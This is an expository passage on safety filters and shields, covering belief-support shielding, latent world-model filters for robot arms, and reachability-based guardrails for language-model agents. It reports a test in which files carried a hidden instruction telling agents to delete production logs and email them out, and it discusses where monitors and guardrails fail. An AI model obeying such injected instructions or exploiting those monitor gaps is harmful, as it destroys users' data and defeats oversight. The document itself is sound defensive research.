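The controller can replace the unknown state with an *information state*, which summarizes its past observations and actions. For the car, this can be the interval of distances that fit all its readings. Suppose the sensor reads 6.5 m at 10 m/s, so the true distance is at least 6 m, and the car brakes at 5 m/s². One step later, the distance must be at least 5 m. If the sensor now reads 5.3 m, that reading alone allows a distance of 4.8 m, which is too short to stop from 9.5 m/s. The two readings together rule out anything below 5 m, so full braking is still safe.

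In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), Carr, Junges and colleagues build shields on this idea for problems with finitely many states. They model these problems as *partially observable Markov decision processes*, in which the agent receives an observation that depends on the state but may not identify it. A *belief* assigns a probability to each state the agent might be in, and the *belief support* is the set of states with nonzero probability.

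After each action, the shield updates the support by taking every state that the action could lead to from the current support and keeping those that could have produced the new observation. It permits an action only if every support that could result is *winning*, meaning that some policy is certain to avoid all bad states from there. The winning supports correspond to the maximal safe set. A support can fail to be winning even if each of its states is safe by itself, as in the two-lane example.

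The designer only has to list the possible transitions and observations, not their exact probabilities, because a bad state must have probability zero however likely the other outcomes are. As with the abstractions of Alshiekh and colleagues, extra transitions only make the shield more cautious, but a missing one voids the guarantee. The main difficulty is the number of supports, which can reach 2ⁿ − 1 for n states, or 1,023 for ten states.

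A shield that only avoids bad states may leave the agent in a dead end where it has no permitted action. Carr and colleagues therefore also require that the agent can still reach its goal with probability one. A policy that keeps trying every permitted action will then eventually reach the goal. In one of their tasks, an agent must reach an exit without being caught by a faster robot, and it can scan the whole grid instead of moving. If the shield blocks two directions because the robot might be there, a scan can rule out some of the robot's possible positions and so unblock those directions.

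The agents trained for 5,000 episodes on each of six grid tasks. Unshielded agents violated the specification an average of 3,153 times per task during training and 1,023 times afterwards, while shielded agents never did. Unshielded agents that received the belief support as an extra input still made unsafe choices.

### Learning the state and the constraint from images

Carr and colleagues still need a list of states and a list of bad ones. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, learn substitutes for both from recorded images and actions. Their *latent safety filter* has three learned parts:

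1. A *world model* compresses camera images into a list of numbers z, the *latent state*, and predicts the next latent state z′ after an action.
2. A *failure classifier* ĥ(z) gives a negative score to latent states from images that people labelled safe and a positive score to those labelled as failures.
3. A reachability function F(z) estimates whether the robot can still avoid failure.

The training algorithm fits F to the discounted reachability equation, with the classifier in place of the constraint function. It uses the world model's predicted transitions, so the robot doesn't have to cause more spills. It also produces a fallback policy trained to minimize F. At runtime, the filter predicts z′ for the proposed action and switches to the fallback unless F(z′) is below zero by a chosen margin.

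In the first test, a simulated car moving at a fixed speed had to steer around a circular obstacle, a problem small enough to solve exactly on a grid. Out of 250 starting states from which the car could stay safe, the image-based fallback kept it safe in 240, compared with 246 for a learned policy that knew the true position.

In the second, a simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could push and tilt the red blocks but not topple them, so the constraint could not simply ban contact. In one failed run, the classifier detected the failure at step 28, when the blocks had fallen, but the reachability function was already positive at step 14, when they began to tip. Over 50 trials, the filter reduced the share of trials with a toppled block from 36% to 20% and raised the success rate from 64% to 80%.

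The third test used a real robot arm and an open bag of Skittles. Nakamura and colleagues recorded 1,300 trajectories, including 150 demonstrations that deliberately spilled sweets, and labelled the images by hand. They then trained a task policy on demonstrations with a sealed bag, so it learned to lift the bag from the wrong end. This policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills involved a single Skittle. A well-trained policy spilled one Skittle in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter did not interfere with it.

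The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth. It failed to prevent spills from bags of Classic and Peanut M&M's, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the image encoder represented the new bags as similar to Skittles bags, but that the world model had never learned how a stiffer bag moves.

They acknowledge that the method has no formal guarantee, because the world model, the classifier and the reachability function can all be wrong. They say that even a perfect solution would only ensure that the robot does all it can to avoid failure in its own representation of the world. The case for the method is that no stronger method is available for handling a bag of sweets, and that its filter still prevented most spills.

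### When the world model has never seen the danger

A learned world model can underestimate danger most in situations that its training data covers least. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car that drives towards a forbidden area missing from the training data. The world model predicts that the car enters the area and then suddenly reappears at a safe location. A reachability function trained on such predictions classifies the area as safe.

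They therefore treat unfamiliarity as a failure. Several networks predict the next latent state, and a number u measures their disagreement. The failure score becomes

max{ĥ(z), κ(u − ε)},

where ε is the highest acceptable disagreement and κ > 0 sets the scale. The reachability function then steers the robot away from unfamiliar situations in advance, as it does from known failures.

Seo and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without letting the top one fall off. They ran each filter from 1,000 starting positions.

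| Filter | Success | Failure | Not finished | Actions filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Known failures and network disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Known failures and total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The last filter, which doesn't separate ignorance from ordinary randomness in the task, had slightly fewer failures but often prevented the robot from finishing. In a test on a real robot arm playing Jenga, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower. The filter that accounted for disagreement had fewer failures than the one that didn't.

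A conformal bound on recorded trajectories determines ε. The bound limits how often the filter flags familiar situations as unfamiliar, but not how many dangerous situations it misses, because no one has a representative sample of unseen dangers.

The networks can also agree and be wrong. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained a world model on a simulated car and then added a slippery zone where the car moves 1.5 times as fast. The networks' disagreement stayed low there, and the car collided under earlier latent filters. They instead compare each predicted latent state with the one the encoder infers from the next image. If recent errors are large, their filter uses the worst value of F in a larger neighbourhood around the next prediction. In the slippery zone, this filter steered the car away in time.

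Their theorem covers the share of steps on which the prediction error exceeds the size of the neighbourhood. It doesn't rule out collisions, since F itself may be wrong and a single step with too large an error may cause one. The filter also detects a change only after it has caused an error, which may be too late if the slippery zone is directly in front of the obstacle.

### What a latent state leaves out

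A latent state is a kind of information state, but it may discard information that safety depends on. Suppose an encoder for the braking car keeps the distance and discards the speed. At 6 m, a car going 10 m/s must brake, while one going 5 m/s can coast. The filter receives the same latent state z in both cases, so it either brakes the slow car unnecessarily or lets the fast one crash.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) examines this overlap between safe and unsafe states. Of the three designs it compares, the one with a separate encoder for safety had the least overlap, blocked the fewest safe actions and reached the most goals. The paper also notes that a certificate on the latent state does not automatically certify the real system.

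Each of these filters also prevents only the failures its classifier learned to recognize. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) trains one filter that takes the constraint as a sentence. It performed about as well as filters trained for single constraints. It also handled some new constraints, though it did worse on these than on familiar ones. It does not guarantee that the robot satisfies the constraint.

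### Guardrails for language-model agents

A language model can act as an agent by choosing purchases, commands or steering instructions. Its developers often add a *guardrail*, usually a classifier that blocks harmful text. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) argues that this approach overlooks harm that can come from the later consequences of an action that looks harmless, and that refusing to act isn't always safe. For example, if an agent steering a car refuses to answer when an obstacle is ahead, the car hits it.

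Their alternative is a safety filter. The state is a language model's encoding of recent text observations and actions. The failure set consists of outcomes in the world, such as a collision or a shopping cart that exceeds the user's budget. The fallback is a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, that they fine-tuned with the discounted reachability equation. The same network estimates whether failure can still be avoided after a proposed action.

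In a simulated driving task, the agent read descriptions of nearby obstacles and chose to steer left, right or straight ahead. When the fallback drove alone, it reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A similar policy that knew the true state succeeded in 85.2%. GPT-5, without special training and with its reasoning set to minimal, succeeded in 39.5%.

Pandya and colleagues then used the filter to protect three other language models. It gave a higher success rate than a conventional guardrail retrained to predict whether the next step would cause a collision. The guardrail had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation stopped whenever it rejected an action. Adding a recovery policy to the guardrail didn't help much, because it had learned to recognize the constrained set and so flagged a collision only when it was one step away. A recovery policy has to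 take over earlier, at the edge of the safe set.

The other tests give weaker evidence. In the shopping task, the agent could remove up to five items to get the cart under $50. The trained model and GPT-4o without special training each succeeded with seven of eight carts, and the untrained 1B model succeeded with five. In another task, the filter gave written advice to a simulated human driver and cut failures from 54.7% to 25.4%. Its prompt included the correct steering action, so this test measured how well it persuaded the driver, not whether it could work out what was safe.

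### A shield built from an agent's logs

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) takes an approach closer to the shields for random systems. It describes the agent's situation with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has permission to write files and whether a person has confirmed the change. Failure means the agent has carried out an irreversible harmful action. The fallback, HALT, ends the task and hands control to a person.

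The shield lists the permitted types of tool call for each combination of facts. From logs of earlier tasks, Baheri and Wei estimate how likely each outcome of a call is, with a margin for sampling error. For example, with 4,000 recorded outcomes, two possible results, 96 rows to estimate and 95% confidence overall, the method may shift up to 3.2 percentage points of probability towards the worse result. They then compute an upper bound on the risk of failure within k more calls:

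V_k(s) = max over permitted calls and plausible probabilities of [average of V_k₋₁(s′)].

V is 1 after a failure and 0 after HALT. The threshold shields discussed earlier assume that the agent behaves as safely as possible after the current action. This formula instead assumes the worst permitted behaviour, so the bound holds for the whole task, whichever language model the shield is used with. An algorithm removes permitted calls until the bound is below the chosen limit.

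On a small grid with known probabilities, one shield had a certified risk of at most 7.2%, while the true risk with the worst possible agent was 0.9%. At each of two sample sizes, the bound held in all 100 repetitions with fresh data.

A second environment imitated a file system. The logs came from a careful scripted agent that completed 4,000 tasks without doing anything dangerous. A shield that estimated probabilities directly from these logs gave the unseen dangers a probability of zero, certified zero risk and let an adversarial agent cause harm every time. Baheri and Wei's method treats a call with too few observations as if it could lead to any outcome on a list the engineer supplies. It blocked 4.2% of the combinations of situation and call, and the adversarial agent caused no harm.

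The scripted agent and six versions of Qwen2.5, a family of open language models, then ran behind this shield. Each agent had 150 tasks, and in 39 of them a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. Without the shield, the agents caused harm in 0% to 84.7% of tasks. With it, they caused none in 1,050 tasks, which puts their average rate below 0.29% with 95% confidence.

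The shield didn't always reduce performance. One 7-billion-parameter model completed 55.3% of its tasks with or without it. A 3-billion-parameter model improved from 3.3% to 38.7% because it went back to ask for confirmation after the shield blocked its first attempt. When set to always pick its most likely answer, the smallest model kept proposing a forbidden call until the episode halted, so it never completed a task.

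### The premises that are missing

The original proof needs a known state, a correct failure set, a model of what each action does, and a fallback that works in every state the filter accepts.

| | Braking car | Robot with the bag | Driving agent of Pandya and colleagues | File-system agent of Baheri and Wei |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | Distance and speed | Encoding of images | Encoding of text | Yes-or-no facts |
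| Failure set | Past the face of the obstacle | Images labelled as spills | Collision or leaving the road | Irreversible harmful action |
| Fallback | Full braking | Learned policy | Fine-tuned language model | HALT |
| Guarantee | No collision at any time | None | None | Limited risk within one task, under assumptions |

The driving agent does not satisfy the last premise. Its monitor recognized as unsafe only 56% of the proposals after which the learned fallback would have failed, whereas the theorem behind safety filters requires 100%. The state is also uncertain, because one text description can fit several real situations. Pandya and colleagues mention that a robust version would have to consider all of them, as shields based on belief supports do, but they use a single estimate. Their method also needs a simulator that reliably reports the consequences of actions, and they acknowledge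 that many tasks for software agents lack one.

Baheri and Wei can still prove a risk bound, but the proof depends on assumptions about the interface. They assume that the engineer's facts contain everything from the past that affects the next outcome. Statistical tests on the logs can reveal a missing fact, and they did when Baheri and Wei deliberately removed the one about confirmation, but passing the tests doesn't prove that the facts are complete. If the outcome probabilities can differ by a total of η depending on the omitted history, the risk bound can rise by up to η/2 per call. With η = 0.01, ten calls could add 0.05 to the bound, which is all of a 5% limit.

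The list of possible outcomes must also be complete. This is plausible for a tool that only reads one file, but much harder for a tool that runs any program the agent writes, because a call labelled "write" could delete files or send email. Switching to a more capable language model doesn't invalidate the proof, but that model may be more likely to find an outcome the engineer left out.

The proof assumes that HALT, which corresponds to the parked car, is safe from every state where no harm has yet occurred. That assumption is reasonable for an agent about to edit a file. But if the agent has moved half the records from one database to another, stopping may leave both unusable, and the designer would need a fallback that finishes or reverses the transfer.
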